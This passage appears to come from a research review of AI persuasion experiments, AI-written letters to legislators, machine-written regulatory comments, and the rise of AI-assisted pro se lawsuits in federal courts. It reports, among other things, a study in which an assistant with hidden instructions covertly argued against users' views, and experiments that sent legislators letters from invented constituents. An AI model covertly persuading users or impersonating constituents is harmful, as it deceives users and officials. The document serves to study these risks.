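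At a human pace, then, the AI argued about as well as a champion debater who had spent weeks preparing. Its advantage came from producing more relevant text in the same time. When it was limited to a human pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments lower and reported learning less, and these ratings fell almost twice as far as those for enjoyment or feeling understood.

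The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An AI might keep its advantage if it wrote 300 words slowly or 50 words quickly. The role of claims is also partly inferred. The number of claims predicted very well which groups of persuaders did best, but the researchers did not vary that number while holding everything else constant.

If claims do explain the difference, each additional claim adds less. Going from 12 claims to 37, a little more than one and a half doublings, raised the effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a persuader who already makes 37 claims would need another 37 to gain 2.6 more points, and a reader patient enough to take them in. This fits the versions of Tullock's contest in which cheap text gives only a reduced advantage.

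The human persuaders also faced restrictions that few lobbyists do. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Someone writing a comment on a regulation has weeks to work, colleagues to help and earlier comments to draw on. A law firm could always produce 37 good claims, or 370, for a client who paid for the hours. In written proceedings, AI mostly offers the same quantity at a far lower price, so it changes least for the parties who could already afford it. A strict length limit, which appeals courts have and agencies lack, would remove much of the advantage of quantity for everyone, as it did for the AI in the experiment.

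Participants were poor at noticing errors. They were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A reader who gets 37 claims in 15 minutes has about 24 seconds for each, including the time to reply.

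### Advertisements, petitions and donations

Campaigns usually choose between a chatbot and an advertisement, rather than between a chatbot and a world champion debater. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with advertisements, using 19,145 participants and two American policy questions, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. It measured the increase in the share of people who supported the chatbot's side, so its results are not comparable with movements along a 100-point scale.

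On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers adapted an estimate from an earlier study. In both comparisons, participants also spent much more time with the chatbot. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The results show that a conversation is more persuasive than a short video, but not how much of the difference is due to AI.

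Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least in both of the study's experiments. Instructing the models to use information made some more persuasive and others less, which counts against the idea that facts do the persuading. In the second experiment, the instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 points to 20 and cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Conversations changed minds more when they urged the participant to do something, but not when they cited more sources and numbers. These results suggest that the throughput explanation will not hold equally well for every model, but they do not flatly contradict it, because Chen and colleagues measured how prominent the evidence was and did not count the claims.

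Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In the last of the four experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums were tiny and participants had only just received the money, so the ratio may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

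*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to change people's minds was not the best way to get them to sign a petition. It drew on 17,950 responses from British adults in two experiments. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition, on subjects such as facial recognition or child poverty, by entering their name and email address on a separate site. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

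The models and strategies that shifted attitudes most did not produce more signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst way to get people to sign, with an effect of 16 points compared with about 24 for an instruction that let the model mix several techniques. However, all the strategies worked fairly well on signing and there were only eight of them, so the researchers could have missed a modest relationship.

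The two effects also appeared mostly in different people, with opinions changing among those who had not supported the petition and signatures coming from those who already did. Organisers of a mass comment campaign aimed at an agency or legislature need only get existing supporters to spend five minutes commenting, and a chatbot seems to be good at that once it has their attention.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

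In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

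One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income, like those in the earlier experiments.

The single chat moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the single chat would have shifted 21 percent of votes and the covert campaign about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from zero.

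Part of the gap comes from participants who never saw the assistant's argument. The researchers had picked basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60 percent. Adjusting for participants who never saw the assistant argue its side doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068.

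The effect may also have faded over time, which could explain another part of the difference. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about twice as large again. This comparison is only suggestive because what participants chose to talk about determined who was in the group. The remaining difference, between 0.14 and 0.36, could reflect how little the assistant said about basic income. Sentences mentioning it totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

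More exposure did not clearly persuade people more, though, and several brief asides apparently have less effect than one real argument. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it as much as everyone else during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would presumably alienate more users.

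Velez and colleagues did not train a model for persuasion, and they point out that a determined company could. On the other hand, few people have firm views on basic income, and covert persuasion would probably work even less well on abortion or in a presidential election. Their experiment also tests only one kind of persuader, a company that covertly uses its own product to influence its users. A campaign or an advocacy group that contacts people openly can argue at full length, if it can get them to reply.

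### Attention, time and distrust

Getting people to reply to a chatbot is expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing that AI has brought. Simon (2026) argues on similar grounds in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that making AI persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. People seldom bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, five weeks before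 the midterm elections.

Campaigns in those elections sought out voters instead. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of candidates who used AI to hold text conversations with voters, thousands in a day, mostly to hear what they cared about and sometimes to change their minds. The experiments studied the same medium. It is unknown whether these conversations changed many votes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no sign that the laboratory results have carried over to the real world. But an effect of a point or two would be very hard to detect in an election result, so the lack of visible success is only moderate evidence that the conversations had no effect.

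The effects also shrink over time. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second £1 donation four and a half months after the first. A voter's conversation with a campaign bot in spring will have lost most of its effect by November, whereas an agency keeps a comment on file and can reread it when it decides.

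A third difference is that people outside an experiment may know that a machine is trying to persuade them, and may object to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign wanted either to inform them or to persuade them, through either a human or a chatbot. On seven-point scales, people rated outreach by chatbot about half a point less acceptable than outreach by a human, and their opinions of the organisation behind it were lower by a similar amount. They also reacted worse to open attempts to persuade them than to attempts to inform them, especially in feeling that their freedom to hold an opinion was under threat.

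People disapproved of the chatbot but were as willing to talk to it as to a human. They were reacting to a one-paragraph description, however, and real behaviour could differ in either direction. Knowing about the persuasion seems to offer some protection. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning that chatbots can sound confident while giving inaccurate or unbalanced answers reduced how much a conversation changed participants' views.

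### From survey participants to officials

Getting attention is the main obstacle to persuading voters, but it is much less of an obstacle with officials, because their staff read what they receive. A lobbyist can bring up basic income without waiting for an official to mention it. The covert experiment is therefore reassuring about chatbots and elections, but much less so about institutions.

In other respects, officials should be harder to persuade. The participants were unfamiliar with the subject and the persuader, had nothing at stake, and could change their answers without giving a reason. An agency lawyer knows the field, knows who paid for the comment, and has to write a justification that a court may examine. Among the public, prior knowledge reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue to 5.4 among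 those who knew relatively more. But the more knowledgeable participants were still survey workers, and we can't safely extend this result to a toxicologist with twenty years at the Environmental Protection Agency. The few experiments on legislators themselves are a better guide.

The experiments also had only one persuader at a time, whereas courts hear the other side and agencies at least invite opposing comments when they make rules. An opponent with an equally capable AI could answer each of the 37 claims and point out the false ones, but the participants had no such help. The experiments therefore didn't measure the effect of a rebuttal, and the models in the previous section suggest that the result of a contest depends heavily on how the other side responds.

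AI persuasion may also affect officials who never talk to a chatbot, because their constituents do. If a chatbot could raise the share of people who write to Congress by as much as it raised petition signing in the second experiment, 3,500 conversations would yield about 700 extra messages, which is as many as one of the busier House offices receives on a normal working day. Campaign software already holds that many conversations in a day. The real yield would be lower, since a letter takes more effort than a signature and a campaign cannot pay each voter to stay for seven minutes.

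## Experiments on lawmakers, agencies and their staff

Those 700 extra messages would matter only if the congressional office receiving them gave them some weight. Researchers have tested how officials react to such messages far less often than they have tested chatbots on the public, because officials are few, busy and hard to recruit. Most of the experiments were run in US state legislatures, which have a little over 7,000 members in total. Researchers sent members emails or briefings on real issues and recorded what they did next. Most of this work predates ChatGPT.

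### Letters from invented constituents

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would answer emails written by AI as readily as emails written by people. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, roughly five each, some written by the students and some by GPT-3. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that they invented sender names for the GPT-3 emails by combining common first names with common surnames.

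Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reports that legislators answered 15.4 percent of the emails written by GPT-3 and 17.3 percent of those written by students. The difference is small but, with this many emails, unlikely to be due to chance. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's emails got fewer replies, by at most about four percentage points. One legislator warmly thanked "Margaret", a 15-year-old whom GPT-3 had invented, for urging wider access to reproductive health care.

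Some legislators noticed that something was wrong. In one letter, a "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with its view on guns, asked whether the writer's name was really Rebecca, and proposed a meeting. The study presumably counted this as a reply, although it doesn't show that the legislator believed the letter was genuine. Others told the researchers afterwards that they had ignored letters that didn't mention the district, or that came from strangers in a district small enough to know people by name. A legislator from a less affluent district explains in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* that constituents there "write like they talk", so the formal letters looked like spam.

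The students were not constituents either. The experiment compared two kinds of invented letter, so it doesn't show how either would have done against real mail from the district.

The two-point gap is also weak evidence about today. A current model would be unlikely to describe Rebecca as a father, and a campaign could give it local details and, as a watchdog group's director pointed out to Gothamist, names from a voter database. But many legislators now have reason to suspect that software wrote a fluent letter, which hardly any did in 2020, and they may also be discarding honest letters that sound too polished.

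### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. They did not measure whether anyone changed a vote. Replies are only a rough measure of credibility, because an office that sends everyone the same acknowledgement will reply even if its staff suspect a machine wrote the letter. Such offices would make the response rates for human and machine letters more similar than the staff's judgments of them.

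Letters that get no reply can still have an effect. A former congressman from New York recalls in The New Republic that briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. A machine-written letter adds one to that tally whether or not anyone answers it, so the reply rate could overstate or understate the letters' influence.

### The same briefing from two messengers

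Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, measured legislators' public support for bills, which is closer to a vote. Between 2016 and 2018 they worked with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive the lobbyists' information about each bill.

The first experiment covered 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and knew many of the members briefed some of them face to face in their offices. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other members the same information. In the other three experiments, in a Northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent information about student aid and building grants, and the researchers counted supportive tweets. The lobbyist in two of these experiments said that such tweets would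 be a big "win".

| Messenger and method | Sign of support | With the information | Without it | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 13.5% | 16.3% | −1.2 |
| Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 26.7% | 16.3% | +4.0 |
| College lobbyist, by email | Tweet | 1.4% | 2.9% | −1.4 |
| College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweet | 2.4% | 3.4% | −0.9 |
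| Trade association president, by email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 |

No lobbyist had a detectable effect. Legislators whom the college lobbyist briefed two years in a row were no more supportive than those who got no briefing in either year.

More than half of the staffer's ten-point lead arose because random assignment happened to give the staffer a disproportionate share of two bills that were popular anyway. Once Camp and colleagues adjusted for the mix of bills, the lead fell to four points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The gap between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance. The evidence for the staffer's influence therefore comes largely from an experiment the year before, in which the same person's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Zelizer describes personally briefing about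 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus in a Southern legislature, so the trusted insider in that earlier experiment may have been one of the researchers.

The findings on lobbyists have limits too. Few legislators tweeted in any group, so a gain of about a point could have gone undetected. The lobbying also began only after the bills existed. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbying may work earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or deciding which problems deserve one, and the subsidy theory of lobbying predicts an effect at that stage.

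They also summarise two earlier experiments. In Yan's, a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents helped. Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists could win a legislator's public support for a budget item by taking a member of the legislator's staff to dinner, but not by making the same pitch in the capitol building. Neither experiment found that expertise alone reliably changed what legislators did.

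### Stories get opened as often as facts

Before information can persuade a legislator, someone in the office has to look at it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, studied this step by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank that sent them. The experiment did not test machine-written text.

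Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails. Emails with stories raised it by 34 percent, but the difference between the two was too small to show that stories worked better. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative increases, not the share of legislators who responded. Economic and ethical arguments did equally well.

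*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition had misidentified, as an example of the stories used. It also reports that offices responded more in states with no AI legislation and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Part-time legislatures with hardly any staff may need outside information most, but they were the least likely to open it. This accidentally gives them some protection from persuasion, but also leaves them less informed.

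Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports on five more randomised trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails about substance use sent to federal and state policymakers who already championed the subject. The trials measured what interests these allies, so the results don't show what wins over opponents.

Chatbots persuaded the public best when they supplied facts, whereas stories worked as well as facts with legislators. The chatbot experiments measured changes of opinion, however, while the experiments on legislators measured clicks. Stories are also easier to fake, because staff can look up a statistic in a fact sheet but can't quickly check whether Margaret has a friend who had an abortion.

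### Borrowed trust

These results give little reason to expect that an AI system lobbying openly for a company would sway legislators. The lobbyists in *The Limits of Lobbying* had accurate, relevant information and good relationships, but they failed to persuade legislators. Software could supply more information, but there is little sign that the lobbyists failed for lack of it. Trust in the source may matter more than the quality of the argument, but the experiments do not establish this because they changed the messenger and kept the argument the same. No experiment has compared how legislators respond to a mediocre argument and a brilliant one from the same lobbyist.

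If trust matters most, the obvious use of AI is to speak through someone the legislator already trusts. Constituents are the easiest choice. AI can invent them, as in Kreps and Kriner's experiment, or find real ones who agree with the cause and help them write. Yan's result suggests that real constituents would have more influence, at least if they telephone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive to the public, but it can also make a supposed constituent seem real. A letter that mentions a local detail, such as the closed bridge on Route 9, passes the test that several legislators applied in 2020.

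Zelizer's work suggests that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a lobbyist who convinced one respected committee member could gain several votes. None of the experiments tested whether software could identify such members.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional offices use AI to sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. When an aide asks a chatbot for the arguments against a bill, the legislator receives the answer as the aide's advice. If the model has drawn on a trade association's material, the association's arguments gain credibility they would have lacked coming from its own lobbyist. How often this happens is unknown.

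Software cannot take lawmakers to dinners like those Grose and colleagues studied, but it can write briefing papers, which could give human lobbyists more time for such dinners. Firms that already employ well-connected lobbyists would gain most from this.

### Two prototypes and what followed

The 2019 test of machine-written comments concerned Idaho's application to change its Medicaid programme. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, ran it using GPT-2, a weaker predecessor of GPT-3. The federal website accepted his 1,001 comments, which made up more than half of those it received on the application. In a follow-up survey, laypeople recruited online did no better than guessing when asked to tell the machine's comments from the others. Weiss told the agency about the comments before they could affect its decision. The test did not examine whether the agency's analysts would have found anything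 in them worth acting on.

About three years later, John Nay tested the prototype that Schneier and Sanders mentioned in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*. GPT-3.5 correctly identified whether a bill in Congress might affect a company in 75.1 percent of 485 cases. Since most bills were irrelevant, answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9 percent, so the model got only about 20 more cases right than that. The previous version had scored 52.2 percent, and Nay reasonably expected the improvement to continue. He also considered the model's confidence fairly well calibrated. That seems generous, because its stated confidence was above 90 percent in 433 of the cases and it was right in 79 percent of those.

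The model wrote a sample letter for the drug maker Alkermes to the sponsor of a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices and would license competitors if the negotiations failed. The model correctly identified that the bill could affect Alkermes. The letter, written in the name of the company's general counsel, enthusiastically supported the bill.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but published tests of them as lobbyists have not kept pace. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave several models real proposals from the Romanian Senate and compared their analysis with the official explanatory memoranda, using text-similarity measures and another language model as the judge. The results show how closely a model can match an official rationale, which is useful for assessing it as an adviser, but the study did not test whether a model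 could persuade senators.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, has assessed AI on a simpler task, summarizing bills. According to Legis1, the service told a House hearing in June 2026 that fewer than 3 percent of 3,000 AI-generated summaries met its accuracy standards. The result depends on which model wrote the summaries and how strict the standards are. A lobbyist deciding which of 200 bills to read can tolerate errors that a research service cannot publish.

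### What legislators receive

Complaints about AI-written mail are easy to find. McCabe, an elected representative, writes that a constituent can now produce a polished 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a legislator who checks every point may spend hours on an answer. McCabe believes the most conscientious representatives suffer most and promises to keep answering people who write in their own words. Westminster Brief's *Technology* records that the British MP Chi Onwurah told the House of Commons in November 2025 about an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots". *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) says Parliament is suffering from "agentic flooding", a surge of public demand that AI has made possible.

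These impressions deserve some weight because they come from people who read a lot of mail. But we can't tell from them what share of the letters AI wrote, or how many of the senders were real. McCabe's telltale signs, such as perfectly balanced paragraphs and long lists of numbered demands, would also appear in letters that some people, such as retired lawyers, write without AI.

Figures on what legislators write are better than figures on what they receive, because speeches and questions are public and mail is private. Davey cites a report in *The Economist* that AI generated one in ten words spoken in Parliament.

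The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions to British ministers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that Commons clerks blamed AI. Part of the increase is due to the 2024 general election, which closed Parliament for almost six weeks and left members less time to ask questions that year. The closure alone could not have doubled the total, and AI plausibly explains much of the rest. In this case, though, legislators themselves created the extra work, and it fell on government departments.

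Even if researchers counted incoming mail carefully, they would have little to compare the count with. In an informal 2024 survey described by Roll Call (2026), House offices reported opening between 10 and 51 new cases a week for constituents who needed help with a federal agency, and these numbers may be undercounts. Because the numbers vary fivefold between offices, a 25% national increase would be hard to detect without records from the same offices over several years.

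### The missing experiments

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of judges, agency officials or congressional staff who read AI-written arguments with those of colleagues who read human-written ones. This is a central gap in the evidence on undue influence. A planned follow-up to Kreps and Kriner's work, *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025), surveys the public about whether writing to politicians still seems worthwhile, but does not test officials.

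Research on judges has mostly put AI in the judge's role. *Judge AI* (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o the same materials that human judges had received in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, which varied the relevant precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges responded more to sympathy and less to precedent than law students did. The model, like the students, followed the law. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) made the same comparison using a later experiment by Klerman and Spamann, in which judges again paid little attention to the law but were not swayed by sympathy either.

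If real judges behave this way, an AI that finds every helpful precedent would be less valuable to a litigant than it appears. But the two sets of human results conflict about sympathy, so they don't clearly show what a litigant should ask the AI to write about instead.

Judges have also received advice from algorithms for years, mainly scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on these tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who discount an official score may still be persuaded by a litigant's brief, even though it is partisan, because it is written to answer their doubts and a score contains little argument.

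One reason for the gap is that experiments need many participants to detect small effects. Suppose that judges rate the strength of a case from 0 to 100, that their ratings typically differ from the average by 25 points, and that AI-written briefs shift them by five. Researchers would need about 400 judges in each group to detect the shift reliably, according to a standard calculation. The total of 800 is more than the number of active federal district judges. Researchers would need fewer if each judge rated several cases.

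An agency could run a useful trial without deceiving anyone. It could take a rule it finished years ago, such as a limit on a solvent, and ask analysts who had not worked on it to recommend a figure from the original file. Half would read the industry's comments as its lawyers wrote them. The other half would read comments an AI had written for the same client, first at the same length and then at any length the AI chose. Toxicologists would agree beforehand on the range the evidence supports. If the second group's recommendations fell outside that range more often, the agency would have direct evidence of undue influence, and comparing the two lengths would show how much of it came from volume.

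## What court records show

Clerks in the US federal courts log every complaint, motion and order with its date. Researchers can use these logs to measure how many more filings the courts have received since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and whether cases now take longer. They have to infer AI's role from the timing of the increase and the wording of the documents.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

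In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' petitions. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, each of which records one event in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order.

For two decades, about 11 percent of the cases involved a pro se litigant. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT appeared. It then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of pro se cases, which had averaged 23,210 a year, reached 41,490. In a second federal database, which Shah and Levy used for most of their detailed results, the share is higher throughout but also rises steeply, from 14.1 percent in 2022 to 19.9 percent in 2025.

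The increase has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a newer count of 29,323 pro se suits for 2026 "as of May". If that count starts in October 2025, when the federal fiscal year began, the full-year total would be between 44,000 and 50,000 at that pace.

Almost all of the increase came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a pro se plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 per year before AI to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a pro se defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

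Shah and Levy also sorted 86 categories of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI came into use. They call the 48 categories where this was more common "simple" and the other 38 "complex". The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, and the complex group includes patents, securities and insurance. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. One would expect this if AI mainly helps people describe what happened to them and ask for a remedy, because the complaint is only a small part of the work in a patent case. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million federal filings, found a similar contrast, with the pro se share rising by 7.4 percentage points in civil rights and 0.1 in intellectual property.

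The contrast is weaker in absolute numbers. Dividing Shah and Levy's docket entries per court by their entries per case implies that pro se cases rose by roughly 80 percent in the complex group too, though from a much smaller base.

Some of those complex cases probably came from Vermont, where pro se suits rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants who wanted a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online for suing in Vermont, whose small court moves quickly. One guide on Reddit advised having Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot write the petition and paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check it.

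These plaintiffs had real grievances, and leaving Vermont out lowers the national share by only half a point. But the court received 25 times its usual number of pro se cases. The increase elsewhere was smaller but widespread. In all but six states, pro se filings in 2025 exceeded their highest annual total before AI, so a local rule change or a generous legal aid office cannot explain the increase.

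### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no comparison group of courts or litigants without it. The researchers can only compare recent years with the trend before 2023, and something else could have changed that trend. They argue that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part.

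Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes, household debt and weaker federal enforcement. According to the response, American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But debt suits would produce more defendants without lawyers, and their number fell. *The New Pro Se* also found that courts waived the filing fee, as they do for people who cannot pay, in 36 percent of pro se cases, down from 42 percent. Hardship may have pushed some people to sue, over a foreclosure for example, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

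Weaker enforcement better explains part of the rise. In 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new litigation. People these agencies might have helped had to sue for themselves, and the largest annual increase in pro se suits came that year. Weaker enforcement doesn't explain the rise in fiscal 2024, which came before these changes.

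Immigration policy could also affect the pro se count. Shah and Levy's simple group includes petitions from detained immigrants, more than half of whom had no lawyer even before AI, so more detentions would raise the count even if no one used a chatbot.

The Georgetown response also disputes how steady the old share was, citing a rise from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012. That would mean the share can change considerably without AI. The recent rise is still larger, and most of it happened in only two years.

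Shah and Levy looked for more direct evidence in the documents. They randomly selected 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, including filings by both lawyers and pro se litigants, and ran them through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Such software sometimes misses AI text and sometimes flags human writing. To check for false alarms, they used the 800 complaints from before 2023, almost none of which could contain chatbot text, and Pangram flagged one. It flagged 1 percent of complaints from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. The last figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

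Shah and Levy chose Pangram because it did best of the four detectors audited in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). The Georgetown response objects that the audit included no legal text. The 800 older complaints are legal text, so they mostly answer this objection about false alarms, but they can't show how much AI text Pangram misses. The response also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as pro se. The sample probably contains too few pro se complaints, because it came from an archive that depends on uploads by users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of AI-written complaints is above 18 percent.

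*The New Pro Se* used a cruder measure that other researchers can inspect. It scored 12,842 pro se complaints, all in civil rights or a mixed category called "other statutory", on three features associated with chatbots: sentences of even length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

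These shares look too small to explain the whole increase in lawsuits. Pro se plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, so about 35 percent of the later cases are additional. If AI wrote only 14 percent of complaints, it can't have written most of the additional ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases. A chatbot may also have told people that they had a claim, or drafted a complaint that they then rewrote, and neither measure would detect that. The detectors may also miss many complaints that AI did write, as the evidence from state courts suggests.

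### Whether the new suits are weaker

Cheaper filing might bring weaker claims, because people with strong ones already had good reason to pay a lawyer. This is hard to test with recent cases, because only the quick ones have ended. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, the average is a year. But among cases filed nine months ago, every finished one took six months, so a researcher who averaged only those would wrongly conclude that courts had become twice as fast.

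Shah and Levy therefore kept only cases that began at least 180 days before their data ended in December 2025, and compared the first 180 days of each. This treats old and new cases equally but ignores anything that happens later. They repeated the analysis with limits from 90 to 365 days and found much the same pattern.

Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and wins stayed below 1 percent. Georgetown Law suggests that the lower loss rate may mean pro se litigants are doing better. But plaintiffs also get nothing when a judge dismisses their case, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79 to 76 percent.

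The number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. This is the best evidence in the records that the new plaintiffs are gaining something by suing. Some payments may have gone to people with good claims that they could not have brought before. Others may be nuisance payments of the kind Rosenberg and Shavell modelled. Settlement terms are usually private, so the two are hard to tell apart.

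*The New Pro Se* compared complaints with and without signs of AI. Among freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with signs of AI and 53.6 percent of the others. Cases with signs of AI were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent). Plaintiffs in both groups won too rarely to compare their win rates reliably.

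This is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes have hardly changed. If 14 percent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points above the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is too little to notice in their figures. Stable overall outcomes are therefore weak evidence that AI-written complaints are as good as others.

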